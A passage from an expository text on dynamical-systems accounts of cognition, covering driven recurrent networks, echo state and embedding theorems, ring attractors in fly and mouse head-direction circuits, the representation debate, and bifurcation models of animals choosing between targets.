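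Di Paolo argued in 2005 that survival is all-or-nothing, whereas a bacterium swimming towards sugar acts as if some conditions were better than others. He therefore held that autopoiesis must be supplemented with adaptivity, an organism's capacity to regulate itself with respect to the limits of its own viability. Beer replied in 2014 that the glider already does more than survive or die, because the state it enters affects what it can survive afterwards. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul add that a glider cannot sense the outer layer of cells that helps to determine its limits, and that other models adapt without sensing their limits directly, so an organism need not detect the limit itself. But a glider is sturdier as a wedge than as a rocket, yet it does nothing to remain a wedge. It changes into a rocket at the next step, even in an empty grid, so the difference between better and worse that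 Beer can measure does not guide the glider.

The derivation removes one difficulty with Beer's earlier agent, for which catching a diamond counted as a mistake only under Beer's scoring rule. Whether a glider has perished does not depend on a scoring rule. This gives the glider a standard for failing, but it still has no state that could be false. The standard also depends partly on the observer, as the three researchers acknowledge. They count a glider as gone if anything disrupts its organisation, even for one step. An observer who allowed a glider to fall apart and re-form at once, as some patterns do, would draw the line between life and death somewhere else.

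## Recurrent networks driven by an outside signal

Beer could list everything that might happen to a glider in its small universe. Nobody can do this for an agent described by differential equations, and Jaeger argues that dynamical modellers lack even a standard way to describe such an agent's surroundings. Logic and probability theory both have one. In logic, the world is a set of objects, and "Peter is tall" is true if the object named Peter belongs to the set of tall things. A statistician treats Peter as one member of a population and height as a function that returns a measurement for each member. Both approaches define exactly how an item in the reasoning relates to the world.

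Dynamical modelling has no agreed account of how attractors in the brain relate to the outside world. According to Jaeger, modellers have usually matched attractors to things inside the head, such as concepts, and rarely to anything outside it. Most of the theory of attractors covers systems without input, so it gave them little help. As far as Jaeger knew in 2020, nobody had tried to express Maturana and Varela's structural coupling in terms of attractors and bifurcations. Beer's work on the glider comes close, but it deals with a cellular automaton, which changes in discrete steps.

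Much of the relevant mathematics comes from machine learning, where engineers feed signals into recurrent networks like those that control Beer's agents.

### Attractors that move

A single neuron without connections is enough to show the difficulty. Let x be its state and e the light that falls on it, and suppose that

dx/dt = −x + e(t).

If the light stays at 1, x settles at 1, and if it stays at 0, x settles at 0. Now let the light vary as e = sin t. At each moment there is still a value at which x would settle if the light stopped changing, and the quasistatic approximation uses this value. But x does not stay there. Once the effect of its starting point has worn off, it follows

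x = (sin t − cos t)/2.

When the light peaks at 1, x is only at 0.5 and still rising. It peaks at 0.71 an eighth of a cycle later, when the light has already fallen to 0.71. x equals the value it would settle at if the light stayed at its current level only twice in each cycle, at its maximum and minimum. Because x keeps leaving that value, the value is not an attractor.

A moving path can still attract the neuron's state. If two such neurons start in different states and receive the same light, the gap between them shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in each unit of time, so both converge on the same path. The *pullback attractor* is a general definition of such a path. Suppose the system could have started in any possible state at some time before t = 0, and then received the input that actually arrived. As the starting time moves further back, the states that the system could be in at t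 = 0 close in on some set, which is the pullback attractor at that moment. *Asymptotic behaviour of dynamical systems with plastic self-organising vector fields* (2018) explains that the name comes from pulling back the starting time in this way. The neuron, started ten units of time earlier from anywhere between −100 and 100, is within 0.005 of −0.5 at t = 0. Repeating this for every moment gives the whole path.

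The definition also works when the input never repeats. If the light grows steadily, with e = t, the pullback attractor is the straight line x = t − 1, even though x grows without limit. Climate researchers face similar steady trends. *Intraseasonal atmospheric variability under climate trends* (2025) gives a case with a straight-line pullback attractor where the usual forward-looking definition is harder to apply.

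But a pullback attractor may not attract anything in the future. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, discuss an example by Peter Kloeden and others. A system with one variable receives a weak input at every step up to time 0 and a strong one from then on. The weak input draws all states towards 0, and the earlier the system starts, the closer it gets, so the pullback attractor is 0 at all times. Under the strong input, 0 repels nearby states, and with the paper's numbers every state except exactly 0 ends up near 0.41 or −0.41. Ceni and colleagues therefore require an attracting response to attract a surrounding region of states uniformly, in both the forward and pullback senses.

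### From the input to its source

The light has to come from somewhere. Suppose that its brightness follows the position of a weight that swings on a frictionless spring. The environment then has two variables, the position e and the velocity v, with

de/dt = v and dv/dt = −e.

When e is sin t, v is cos t, so the neuron's settled state is

x = (e − v)/2.

The neuron receives only the weight's position, but its state also depends on the velocity. When the weight passes the middle, x is −0.5 on the way up and 0.5 on the way down, because the neuron's state is still affected by the earlier light, which was dim when the weight was low and bright when it was high.

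Here the state of one system has become a function of the state of another, which physicists call *generalised synchronisation*. *Generalized synchronization in the presence of dynamical noise* (2025) traces the study of synchronisation to Christiaan Huygens, who in 1665 described two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam. Synchronised clocks settle into a fixed, simple relation, but in generalised synchronisation the relation can be any function, so an observer looking for a resemblance between the two motions might miss it.

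The usual explanation of why a network's state becomes a function of its environment's state relies on the *echo state property*, a term Jaeger introduced in 2001. A network has this property if an input that reaches back indefinitely allows only one sequence of states, so that it makes no difference how the network started. The spring's equations can run backwards, so the weight's present position and velocity determine all its past positions, which in turn determine the neuron's state. In *Attractor Reconstruction by Machine Learning*, Lu, Hunt and Ott (2018) give this argument for any environment whose rule can run backwards. They add that the function from environment state to network state need not be continuous, so in principle a tiny difference in the environment could correspond to a large one in the network. The function is guaranteed to be continuous if the network is uniformly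 contracting, which means that any two of its states get closer by at least a fixed proportion at each step when they receive the same input.

The theory has grown since Jaeger's survey. In *Contraction, Criticality, and Capacity*, Singh, Sankaranarayanan and Raman (2025) proved that the echo state property, together with a limit on how sharply the network can respond, makes the influence of old inputs decay geometrically. *Generalized synchronization in the presence of dynamical noise* extends the mathematics to environments subject to random disturbance, where the present no longer exactly determines the past, and applies it to recordings of electrical activity in the brain. *On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks* (2025) studies the size of the moving attractors. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) is a tutorial review of the field.

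### Keeping the shape of the environment's attractor

A function can lose information. The single neuron is at 0 whenever the weight's position and velocity are equal, which happens twice in each swing, so its state cannot tell the two occasions apart. A second neuron that responds twice as fast, with dy/dt = 2(e − y), settles to y = (4e − 2v)/5. With both neurons one can work out the weight's state exactly:

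e = (5y − 4x)/2 and v = e − 2x.

As the weight goes through its cycle, the pair (x, y) traces a closed loop. The loop is a stretched and tilted copy of the weight's cycle, with a different point for each of the weight's states. Mathematicians call such a copy an *embedding*.

The mathematician Floris Takens proved in 1981 that a list of successive measurements of a single quantity nearly always gives an embedding, provided that the list is long enough. If the environment's states form a space of q dimensions, 2q + 1 measurements suffice. A swing of fixed size has one dimension, because a single number says how far round the cycle the weight is, so three successive brightness readings would do. (Two neurons were enough above because the example is so simple.)

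Hart, Hook and Dawes (2019), in *Embedding and Approximation Theorems for Echo State Networks*, asked whether a randomly connected network would do the same job. In an echo state network, engineers leave the random connections between neurons fixed and train only the readout, which turns the network's state into an output. Hart, Hook and Dawes proved that if the connections are weak enough, the network's state becomes a smooth function of the environment's state. To show that this function can be an embedding, they built a chain of neurons in which each passes a weakened signal to the next, so that the neurons together hold the most recent measurements. They then proved that if a network's function is an embedding, it remains one when the network is altered slightly. A random network with at least 2q + 1 neurons therefore has some chance of producing an embedding, and they conjectured that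 the chance is 100 per cent.

Grigoryeva, Hart and Ortega (2020), in *Chaos on compact manifolds*, proved that the smooth function exists for a large class of networks whose memory of past inputs fades. Their *Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems* (2021) proved a stronger claim for linear networks, in which each neuron adds up what it receives. If such a network has at least 2q + 1 neurons and random connections, it almost surely gives an embedding, for nearly any measured quantity. Takens's theorem is the special case in which the network is a plain chain. The result assumes that the environment has a bounded set of states and follows a fixed rule that can run backwards, so it applies well to a spring but poorly to a street.

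Lu and colleagues tested what such a copy can do when the signal stops. Their environment was the Lorenz system, three equations derived from a model of convection in air. The system's state moves chaotically around two lobes. A random network of 2,000 neurons received the three variables for 160 units of time, and the researchers used the last 60 to fit a readout that estimates the next input from the network's state. They then disconnected the Lorenz system and fed the readout's estimates back into the network.

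Lu and colleagues ran this experiment with two versions of the network that differed only in how strongly the input acted on it. Both predicted the Lorenz system well for about 10 units of time, then drifted from its actual path, as predictions of a chaotic system must. At an input strength of 0.014, the network kept moving as the Lorenz system does, around the same two lobes. At 0.012, it fell into a repeating cycle that is not on the Lorenz attractor. They calculated how fast small deviations from the copied attractor grow or shrink and found that the rate changed sign at about 0.013, so there is a bifurcation between the two settings. On their account, both networks copied the attractor while the signal lasted, but the copy made with the weaker input was unstable once the network had to run on its own estimates.

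### Two responses to the same signal

A network without the echo state property can respond to one signal in several ways. The two-variable walking model had an equation of this kind:

dx/dt = x − x³ + u.

The system dx/dt = x − x³ + u has two attractors when u is held constant within 0.385 of zero (the exact limit is 2/(3√3)). If u varies but stays within this range, a state above 0.577 can never fall below it, because x − x³ equals 0.385 there, which outweighs any negative input in the range. All states above 0.577 converge on one moving path, and all states below −0.577 converge on another. Even an observer who knows everything about the environment cannot tell which path the system is on without knowing where it started.

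A stronger input can remove this dependence on the starting point if it lasts long enough. With u at 0.4, a system that starts at −1 takes about 17 units of time to reach 0, because it moves very slowly past the place where the lower attractor used to be. If u returns to 0 after 10 units, the state goes back to −1. If u stays at 0.4 for 20 units, the state crosses over and remains on the upper side. After that, x depends on the sign of the last long, strong input. The University of Exeter's *Tipping points and non-autonomous systems?* describes the general phenomenon, in which a slow change of input can suddenly alter the number of stable states, and faster changes add effects that depend on their rate.

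Ceni and colleagues count the stable responses of a network to a given input and call the number its *echo index*. One of their examples is a close relative of the equation above, a single neuron with the rule

x[k+1] = tanh(1.01 x[k] + w u[k+1]),

where the function tanh keeps the state between −1 and 1, u is a random number in the same range, and w scales the input. Without input the neuron has attractors near 0.17 and −0.17. When w is 0.0006, just below the critical value of about 0.0007, there are two responses. When w is 0.01, there is one response, which wanders back and forth between the places where the two attractors used to be. At 0.05 it wanders around 0 and no trace of them is left.

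They also proved that this holds more widely. If a network has several sufficiently stable resting points under constant input, each becomes a separate response when the input varies slightly, while large inputs generally leave only one. *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (2023) adds that the number of responses can depend on how many steps the same input lasts, as it does for the pulses of 0.4. It also notes that inputs are never fully predictable in practice, so nobody can guarantee the echo state property for a working network.

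A network can benefit from having two possible responses to the same input. Ceni and colleagues trained a network of 500 neurons to copy one of two signals that arrive continuously. Brief pulses, about one every hundred steps, indicate which signal to copy until the next pulse. After training, they switched off the pulses and started the network from 100 random states. Every run converged on one of two moving attractors, one for each signal. The network's state therefore depends on both the signals it is receiving and the last pulse, and that state is the only trace of the pulse.

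### When the agent affects the signal

In all these results the environment affects the network but not the other way around, so the term C(x_a), through which an agent affects its surroundings, has dropped out of Jaeger's equations. An agent's movements, by contrast, change what it senses.

The spring shows what difference this makes. Let the neuron push on the weight with a force equal to half its own state, so that

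dv/dt = −e + x/2,

and leave the neuron's equation as it was. The weight, which would have swung for ever, now loses half its swing every four units of time and comes to rest. If the neuron pulls where it used to push, the swings grow instead. The cycle that the neuron's state used to follow no longer exists in either case, and the only attractor the pair can have is the resting point they share.

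While the swing dies down, the neuron's state still becomes a function of the weight's position and velocity, but the function is now about 0.46e − 0.70v instead of 0.5e − 0.5v. The agent's action has changed how its inner state corresponds to the world. The new function is easy to find here because both equations are linear and can be solved together. The general proofs do not carry over, because they assume that the environment's present state determines its past. When the agent acts, the weight's past also depends on the agent's past.

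One can still record everything the neuron receives during a run and treat the recording as a given input, as one could with the chaotic neuron of Froese and colleagues. The pullback attractor and the echo state property are then well defined. This gives a path for the neuron but no function that links the path to the environment. Jaeger asked for a theory of attractors and bifurcations that emerge simultaneously in agent and environment, but the theorems about driven networks cover only the environment's influence on the agent.

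### Is a copied attractor a representation?

Hart and colleagues apply their conjecture to an organism with randomly connected neurons and a single sense organ, which measures something like the average brightness around it. If the conjecture is right, the dynamics of the environment are embedded in the organism's nervous system without learning or natural selection. They define cognition as computing on "our representation of the environment", and conclude that only this computing has to evolve or develop.

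Receiving one number at a time is enough for a recurrent network to acquire a state from which everything about its environment can be worked out, including quantities that no sense organ measures. This is awkward for Maturana and Varela, who held that no ready-made information passes into an organism from outside. Von Glasersfeld's position fares better, because the network's copy of its environment has the same pattern of change as the original but not the same coordinates. Many different worlds would produce the same copy, and the organism cannot check which of them it lives in.

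The stand-in test is harder to pass than Hart and colleagues suggest. Physical systems can serve as the random network, such as the bucket of water that Lu and colleagues mention. If someone taps the bucket in time with the swinging weight, the ripples may embed the weight's motion, but nothing in the bucket uses them to deal with the weight. Likewise, the random nervous system contains a state from which a representation could be made. That state becomes a representation when something else in the animal acts on it in place of the environment, as the readout does in Lu and colleagues' network. The computing that Hart and colleagues leave to evolution and learning is therefore part of what makes the state a representation.

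While the signal continues, the copy cannot be wrong, because its state is whatever the environment has made it, but a readout of the copy can be. Suppose a readout uses the formula e = (5y − 4x)/2 to find the weight's position from the two neurons, and someone replaces the spring with one that swings twice as fast. When the weight passes upward through the middle at full speed, the neurons' states are x = −0.4 and y = −0.5, so the formula puts the weight at −0.45 instead of 0. This is an error in the same sense as a misprint in a tide table, because the formula was meant to give the position. That purpose came from the person who chose the formula, as the governor's purpose came from Watt, and an embedding theorem does not establish such a purpose in an animal.

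The echo state property makes the absence test harder to pass, because the influence of past input fades. Without light, the single neuron loses 63 per cent of its activity in each unit of time. Lu and colleagues' network does much better once it takes its own estimates as input, because it continues to predict the system without receiving any signal from it. It can also go wrong in a way that the driven copy cannot. At an input strength of 0.012, its estimates traced a cycle that the Lorenz system never follows.

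The network that copies one of two signals passes the absence test in another way. After a pulse ends, the network's state still carries the pulse's instruction, which determines the signal it copies. If a disturbance pushed the network from one moving attractor to the other, it would copy the wrong signal because the state that is supposed to carry the last instruction would be wrong. Training gave the state this function, so the experimenters still set the standard of correctness. But the state does what a representation has to do, and it is an attractor in a system whose input never stops changing.

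## Animals keeping and choosing a direction

Fruit flies have a network of neurons that tracks which way the fly is facing and holds its state when its input signal stops. The network lies in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the brain.

### A compass in the fly's brain

Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, recorded the activity of a whole population of neurons in the ellipsoid body of walking flies. They held each fly's head still under a microscope and let its legs turn a 6-millimetre ball that floated on air. The neurons carried a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. A curved display around the fly showed a bright vertical stripe, which moved as the fly turned the ball, much as a fixed object would appear to move.

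Each neuron receives its input in one wedge of the doughnut. At any moment the active neurons formed a single "bump" about 80 degrees wide. When the fly turned, the bump moved around the ring with the stripe. A scene with many features also produced one bump of about the same width, so the ring does not hold a picture of the scene. Two identical stripes produced one bump too, although it occasionally shifted relative to them, as if the fly had confused one stripe with the other.

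When the stripe was straight ahead, the bump might be at the top of the ring in one fly and at the side in another, and its position relative to the stripe sometimes changed between trials. The bump still moved in a regular way, and one circuit of the stripe took it all the way round the ring, although the display covered only 270 degrees.

Normally the stripe and the fly's own turning indicate the same heading. To separate the two cues, Seelig and Jayaraman suddenly moved the stripe by 60 or 120 degrees, 50 times in six flies. The bump usually followed the stripe, though sometimes slowly. They then left 11 flies in darkness. The bump still followed the ball's turning, but errors built up. When a fly stood still in the dark, the glow often faded, and when the fly set off again, the bump reappeared near its old place. Stops averaged 6.7 seconds, and some lasted more than 30. Across 499 stops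 the bump showed no consistent shift in one direction, but the individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 44 degrees.

In *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017) found how turning moves the bump. A second population of neurons responds to both heading and turning, with one set for clockwise turns and a mirror-image set for anticlockwise turns. These neurons' connections to the compass neurons are shifted round the ring, so a turn adds activity on one side of the bump and moves it in that direction.

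### A ring of attractors

Theorists had proposed such a circuit decades earlier. In a ring attractor network, each neuron excites its neighbours on the ring and inhibits the rest. This is the activation field of the infant reaching model with its line of directions closed into a circle, and its bump is a self-sustaining peak. If the strength of a connection depends only on the angle between two neurons, a bump that can rest in one place can rest in any other, so the attractor is a ring of states, one for each position of the bump. Activity that is too wide or has two humps settles back into one of these states, but a bump that is pushed along the ring stays in its new position.

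In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017) tested this by creating an artificial bump in the network. They bred flies whose compass neurons became active under laser light, tethered them so that they beat their wings in place, and lit one part of the ring. As the artificial bump grew, the natural one faded. When the laser went off, the artificial bump settled at the usual strength and either stayed for several seconds or slowly drifted away.

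When experimenters lit two places at once, enough power at one always suppressed the bump of activity at the other, so the neurons inhibit one another. Inhibition alone could keep the activity to one bump, but that bump should then sometimes vanish and reappear far away. In the fly it drifted through neighbouring positions. When a stripe suddenly moved a short distance, the bump usually slid, and after larger shifts it more often jumped. Forcing a jump took about the same laser power at 90 degrees as at 180, which fits a network with narrow excitation and uniform inhibition.

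A small model shows what a ring attractor does with and without a landmark. Let θ be the fly's heading and ψ the heading that corresponds to the bump's position, and let the fly turn at a rate ω:

dθ/dt = ω

dψ/dt = gω + k sin(θ − ψ).

Here g is how far the bump moves for each degree of turning, and k is the strength with which a visible landmark pulls the bump into place. The error e = ψ − θ then obeys

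de/dt = (g − 1)ω − k sin e.

With k at 1 per second and the fly standing still, a small error shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in a second. In the light, the bump's position comes to depend on the heading alone, which is a case of generalised synchronisation. In the dark, k is zero, so an existing error stays, and if g is 0.9, a full turn adds another 36 degrees to it. The bump's position now depends on where it was when the light went out, so the network no longer has the echo state property. A network that kept this property in the dark could not remember a direction.

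The model leaves out jumps, in which one bump fades away while another grows, because describing them requires the whole ring. It also assumes that every position on the ring is equally stable. In a real network, small irregularities in the connections would make the bump drift slowly towards some positions.

### The ring in mice

Mammals have head direction cells, each of which fires most when the head points one way. In *Internally organized mechanisms of the head direction sense*, Peyrache, Lacroix and colleagues (2015) recorded groups of these cells in part of the thalamus and part of the cortex of mice. Cells that fired together when the mice were awake also fired together during sleep, as if a packet of activity about 60 degrees wide were still moving over a ring.

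Researchers later looked for the ring directly. If one records 40 cells, their activity at each moment is a point in a space of 40 dimensions. The researchers found that these points formed a closed loop, without using any measurement of where the mouse was facing. Position along the loop matched the direction of the head, once they had chosen a starting point and whether to read the loop clockwise or counterclockwise. In rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the phase in which most dreaming happens in people, the loop was almost identical to the waking one. The state wandered along it at random, and activity that left the loop tended to return. In non-REM sleep, the overall level of activity also rose and fell, and the loop widened into a cone.

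A sleeping mouse is not turning its head, so this wandering state is not tracking anything. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network*, a 2024 paper on the mouse cortex, describes it as a drifting "virtual" heading that the brain generates itself. This is good evidence that the ring comes from the network and not from the senses, but weaker evidence about representation, because nobody has shown that anything in the sleeping mouse uses this heading in place of a real one.

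The evidence for a ring attractor is more complete in the fly than in mammals. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables with a handful of neurons* (2024), the fly circuit has both the connections and the dynamics of a ring attractor, while researchers have not yet been able to measure the connections among head direction cells in mammals.

The direction the ring tracks also depends on the input it receives. *Head direction cells use a head-referenced dual-axis updating rule in 3D space* (2026) deals with animals that climb and tilt. Describing a head's orientation in space takes three angles, but one ring can keep a consistent facing direction relative to the ground because the cells combine rotations about the direction of gravity with rotations about the head's own axis. Researchers do not yet know how the network behaves on some paths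 that take the animal upside down. In flies, the landmark may be the sun or even the wind. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (2026) reports that the bump stayed aligned with heading while flies followed the edge of an odour plume, leaving and re-entering it, with the wind as their landmark.

### Who uses the compass

*A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (2026) explains how an insect can use its heading to keep to a course. Other neurons near the compass appear to hold a goal direction on the same ring. Steering neurons work in pairs, and their relative activity depends on the difference between heading and goal, so the insect turns left or right until the two agree. The same position of the bump can therefore lead to a left or a right turn, depending on the goal, so the bump is not simply an instruction to turn.

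In 2019 Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues directly tested flies for a representation by setting an inner state to a false value. The researchers artificially rotated the bump while the flies were walking on a steady course. The flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would return the bump to its previous position, although their course had been correct. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) used similar stimulation to trace the path from the compass towards a neuron whose activity predicts large turns.

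The compass does much better on the three tests than the governor or the walking leg. The steering circuit uses the bump in place of a view of the landmark, the bump remains when the landmark is gone, and it can be wrong by a definite number of degrees. The compass's attractor is a circle, as is the range of headings it tracks. The fly's circuit uses this shared shape: neighbouring positions on the ring correspond to neighbouring headings, and the neurons that respond to turning rely on this when they push the bump. The shared shape alone would prove little, since the hour hand of a clock also moves in a circle but has nothing to do with which way its owner is facing.

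### Covariation is not content

Hutto and Myin would still deny that the bump has content. Their argument in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) starts with covariation, the lawful relation between two things that vary together. The number of rings in a tree trunk covaries with the tree's age, whether or not anybody cuts the tree down. But the rings are not a claim about the tree's age, because a claim can be true or false, whereas a mismatch between the rings and the age only means that the two covary less. Scientists who speak of information in the brain mostly mean covariation. Hutto and Myin conclude that this information is not content, and that anyone who thinks nervous systems contain contentful information has to explain where the content came from, which they call the Hard Problem of Content.

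They then argue that public practices with shared standards of correctness solve the problem, but natural selection does not. They conclude that basic minds, which do not depend on such practices, have no content.

Their opponents mostly accept that covariation is not enough for representation. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), adds function. A system has the function of producing an outcome if it does so reliably under varied conditions and if natural selection, learning or the organism's survival has helped to keep that outcome in place. An inner state represents something when the system exploits a relation between the two, either a correlation or a correspondence between structures, and that relation explains how the system achieves the outcome. Holding a course is such an outcome for the fly, and the correlation between bump and heading explains how the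 fly does it. When the bump drifts, the correlation fails and the fly goes off course.

Gualtiero Piccinini also appeals to function. With Eric Thomson, he argued in 2018 that neuroscientists observe and manipulate neural representations in the laboratory, so these are not a philosopher's hypothesis. The fly experiments are a good example, since researchers see the bump, displace it and find that the fly corrects a turn it never made. Anyone who does not already accept that such a state has content will say that the researchers observed a bump, not a representation.

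In a 2016 paper on predictive coding, Paweł Gładziejewski argued that a state is a representation if it does what a map does. It must resemble its target in structure, guide action, be usable when the target is not present, and allow the user to detect errors. The compass meets the first three conditions. It arguably meets the fourth, because when a landmark comes into view, the bump moves by the amount of the mismatch. It is less clear whether this counts as detecting an error or only correcting one. In the one-variable model, the term k sin e makes the correction, and no separate part measures e.

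Radical enactivists have an answer to each addition. Hutto and Myin accept that evolution has given organisms responses directed at particular things, and that these responses can misfire. In their view, a response that misfires has failed without being wrong about anything. They also accept a familiar objection that selection is too coarse to fix content. Frogs snap at flies, but also at small dark pellets. Selection favoured the snapping because it brought in food, which does not settle whether the frog's visual state is about flies, food or small dark moving things. On structure, Hutto and Miguel Segundo-Ortin have argued that an organism can exploit a similarity between its inner states and the world without those states having content, much as a key works because its shape matches the lock.

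The answer about failure is less convincing for the compass than for an engine. A fly can go off course because its legs are weak, even though the bump is in the right place, or because the bump is 40 degrees off, even though every neuron is working normally. In the second case, turning on a light moves the bump and corrects the steering. Bechtel's account of controllers lacked this distinction.

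The circuit also determines what the bump has to match. The goal is a position on the same ring, so the comparison works only if the bump has the same relation to the surroundings as when the fly acquired the goal. This relation can differ between flies, and no designer has to specify the right one. Whether the bump is right is harder to judge in the experiments than in a free fly, because a tethered fly's body does not turn. In Kim and colleagues' flying flies, the bump stayed put in the dark while the animals tried to turn, perhaps because their balance organs gave no normal signal. The bump then matched the position of the body but not the turn the wings were trying to make.

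A radical enactivist can accept all this and say that it describes a condition for steering successfully, not something the fly takes to be true. The objection about selection also still applies in part, because the circuit doesn't determine whether the bump is about the fly's heading, its angle to the stripe or its angle to the strongest landmark. Shea can accept some of this vagueness, since all three readings predict the same errors in these experiments, but Hutto and Myin want content to be as specific as a sentence.

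The fly's bump is a representation by the definition used here. If content requires a claim that could be put into words, the bump is not a representation, and learning more about the ring probably won't change that. Hutto and Myin's conclusion about all basic minds is less secure than their point about covariation, because it depends on the failure of every attempt so far to derive content from biology. Those failures make content in basic minds doubtful without ruling it out. Hutto and Myin's critics also ask how creatures without content could have started the practices that are supposed to create it.

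### Walking between two pillars

An animal that knows its heading from a compass still has to choose where to go. Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives*, studied how animals choose between several equally good targets. In their model, the animal's brain has a group of neurons for each target. Groups excite each other if their targets lie in similar directions and inhibit each other if the directions are far apart. The animal moves in the average direction of all the active neurons' targets.

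For very many neurons the model becomes a set of differential equations. Let k be the number of targets and n_i the active neurons in group i as a fraction of all the neurons, so that n_i is at most 1/k. In suitable units,

dn_i/dt = (1/k) / (1 + exp(−2k h_i/T)) − n_i, where h_i = Σ_j J_ij n_j.

T is the amount of noise in the neurons, and h_i is the support that group i gets from all the groups, including itself. The strength of the interaction between two groups is

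J_ij = cos(π(θ_ij/π)^ν),

where θ_ij is the angle between their targets as the animal sees them, in radians, and ν sets how finely the neurons distinguish directions. If ν is 1, J is just the cosine of the angle. It is 1 for targets in the same direction, zero for targets at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose an animal approaches two identical pillars. From far away, the angle between them is small and J is close to 1. Each group supports the other, both stay active, and the animal heads for the gap. As it gets closer, the angle widens and J falls, becoming negative beyond a right angle. At a critical angle, the balanced state turns from an attractor into a repeller. Any slight excess of activity in one group then grows and shuts down the other, so the animal turns towards one pillar.

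The equations give a critical angle of about 135 degrees when ν is 1 and T is 0.2. Changing the noise changes this angle, but never brings it below about 124 degrees. If ν is 0.5, pillars 45 degrees apart affect the neurons as if they were 90 degrees apart, and the critical angle with T still at 0.2 is about 102 degrees. In that case, an animal that first sees the pillars 60 degrees apart will walk a little over half the distance to the line between them before it chooses.

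At low noise, unlike with the buckling ruler, heading for either pillar becomes an attractor before heading for the gap stops being one, so random fluctuations can make the animal choose early. Close to the critical angle, a very small difference between the pillars also has a large effect. Sridhar and colleagues point out that this sensitivity helps an animal pick the better of two similar options, and that nobody had to build it into the model.

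### Flies, locusts and fish

They tested the model in virtual reality. Sixty tethered flies could walk towards black pillars in white surroundings, half of them with two pillars and half with three. Locusts were tested too, and 122 of 156 met the criteria for analysis. Most of the animals that chose a pillar headed in the average direction of the pillars at first, then turned abruptly towards one. At the turn, the angle between the pillars was about 110 degrees for flies and 90 for locusts. Flies can see details as fine as about 8 degrees and locusts about 2, so an inability to tell the pillars apart does not explain why they first headed between them. To check that the branching was real, the researchers shuffled the sideways positions between paths. The shuffled data fitted a branching curve much less well (p < 0.01).

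The angles for both insects are below the 124 degrees that the model with plain cosines allows, apart from early choices caused by noise. Setting ν to 0.5 makes the neurons exaggerate the differences between directions in front of the animal, which brings the model into the right range.

With three pillars, the animals first gave up the leftmost or the rightmost one, then chose between the remaining two. Each choice is roughly even, so over many trials the middle pillar should get about half the visits and each outer one a quarter. If an animal instead added up the pulls of all three, left and right would cancel and it would go to the middle.

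About 30 per cent of the flies and locusts went straight to one pillar instead. Sridhar and colleagues can reproduce such paths by giving those individuals a smaller ν, and they mention other explanations, such as a habitual preference for turning left. Letting ν differ between individuals makes the model harder to refute, though the researchers' conclusions hold when they include the direct paths.

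A young zebrafish followed two virtual fish that swam side by side. It swam between them when they were close together and followed one or the other when they were further apart. With three virtual fish, two of them 3 centimetres apart and the third 9 centimetres from its neighbour, the real fish treated the close pair as one target. It spent about as much time behind the pair as behind the third fish, as the model predicted.

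The paths are stronger evidence for a bifurcation than for this particular circuit, because Sridhar and colleagues did not record from neurons in these experiments. *Selective decision-making and collective behavior of fish by the motion of visual attention* (2024) reproduced key features of the zebrafish results with a model in which the fish's attention moves between its neighbours.

### An endless series of choices

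Gorbonos, Gov and Couzin (2023), in *The Geometrical Structure of Bifurcations During Spatial Decision-Making*, worked out where the bifurcations lie. They assumed that the animal moves slowly enough for its neurons to settle at every point of its path. With two targets, the critical points form a curve that joins the targets. With three, each pair of targets has such a curve, and all bifurcations after the first fall on these curves wherever the animal starts.

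For some arrangements of targets, this produces strange paths. In one, two targets stand to the sides and a third stands a little further on in the middle. With ν at 1, an animal heading for the middle target alternates between turning towards one outer target and compromising between the other two, and the turns get closer together without end as it approaches. With four targets, the paths can loop and never reach two of them. Reducing ν spreads the bifurcations out, and in one arrangement a ν of about 0.55 or less cut their number from infinity to three. Gorbonos and colleagues suggest that a distorted sense of direction evolved because it prevents endless indecision. This is possible, but they note that ordinary noise also breaks the loops, so the same benefit might have come without the distortion.

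They also found that when the animal moves at a realistic speed, its neurons have no time to settle. In their simulations, only two branches left each bifurcation, although the equations for settled neurons allowed up to four. The neurons went to the nearest of the new states, and the animal kept moving.

Strickland and Bernoff (2026), in *A weighted model of perception and decision-making between targets of finite size*, replaced the points in these models with round targets that look larger from nearby. The model still reproduced the observed choice between two targets, but with three targets the series of two-way choices disappeared. Instead, the animal's heading bifurcates and then returns to the middle target, while the outer targets become attractors separately. An animal with little noise would nearly always go to the middle. Noise can restore the ratio of one to two to one, so the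 regularity in the animals' choices may depend more on noise than the original model implied. They also showed that point targets are a special case, because the behaviour with round targets does not approach the behaviour with point targets as the round targets shrink.

The bifurcation also works in a robot. In *From Vision to Decision*, Wang, Sebastián and colleagues (2026) gave every pixel of a drone's camera its own model neurons, driven by how much the pixel looked like part of a target. The drone used no map and flew in the average direction of the most active neurons. In simulations of symmetrical layouts, two standard steering methods got stuck between the targets, while the network chose each target about equally often.

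### What the two cases link

In the compass, an attractor corresponds to a variable in the world, and in the choice between pillars, a bifurcation corresponds to a geometrical relation between the animal and its targets. The choice model also contains both halves of Jaeger's equations. The angle between the targets determines which attractors the neurons have, the neurons determine where the animal goes, and its movement changes the angle, a step that the theorems about driven networks did not include.

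The neurons involved in choosing a target have a weaker claim to represent something than the compass does, because an animal that picks the left of two identical pillars has made no error, and the pillars are in view until it arrives. Sridhar and colleagues' model also assumes that the brain already represents the directions of the targets, so it explains how an animal settles on one target but not how it comes to have targets. Wang and colleagues' use of pixels fills part of this gap, but someone still had to decide what a target looks like.

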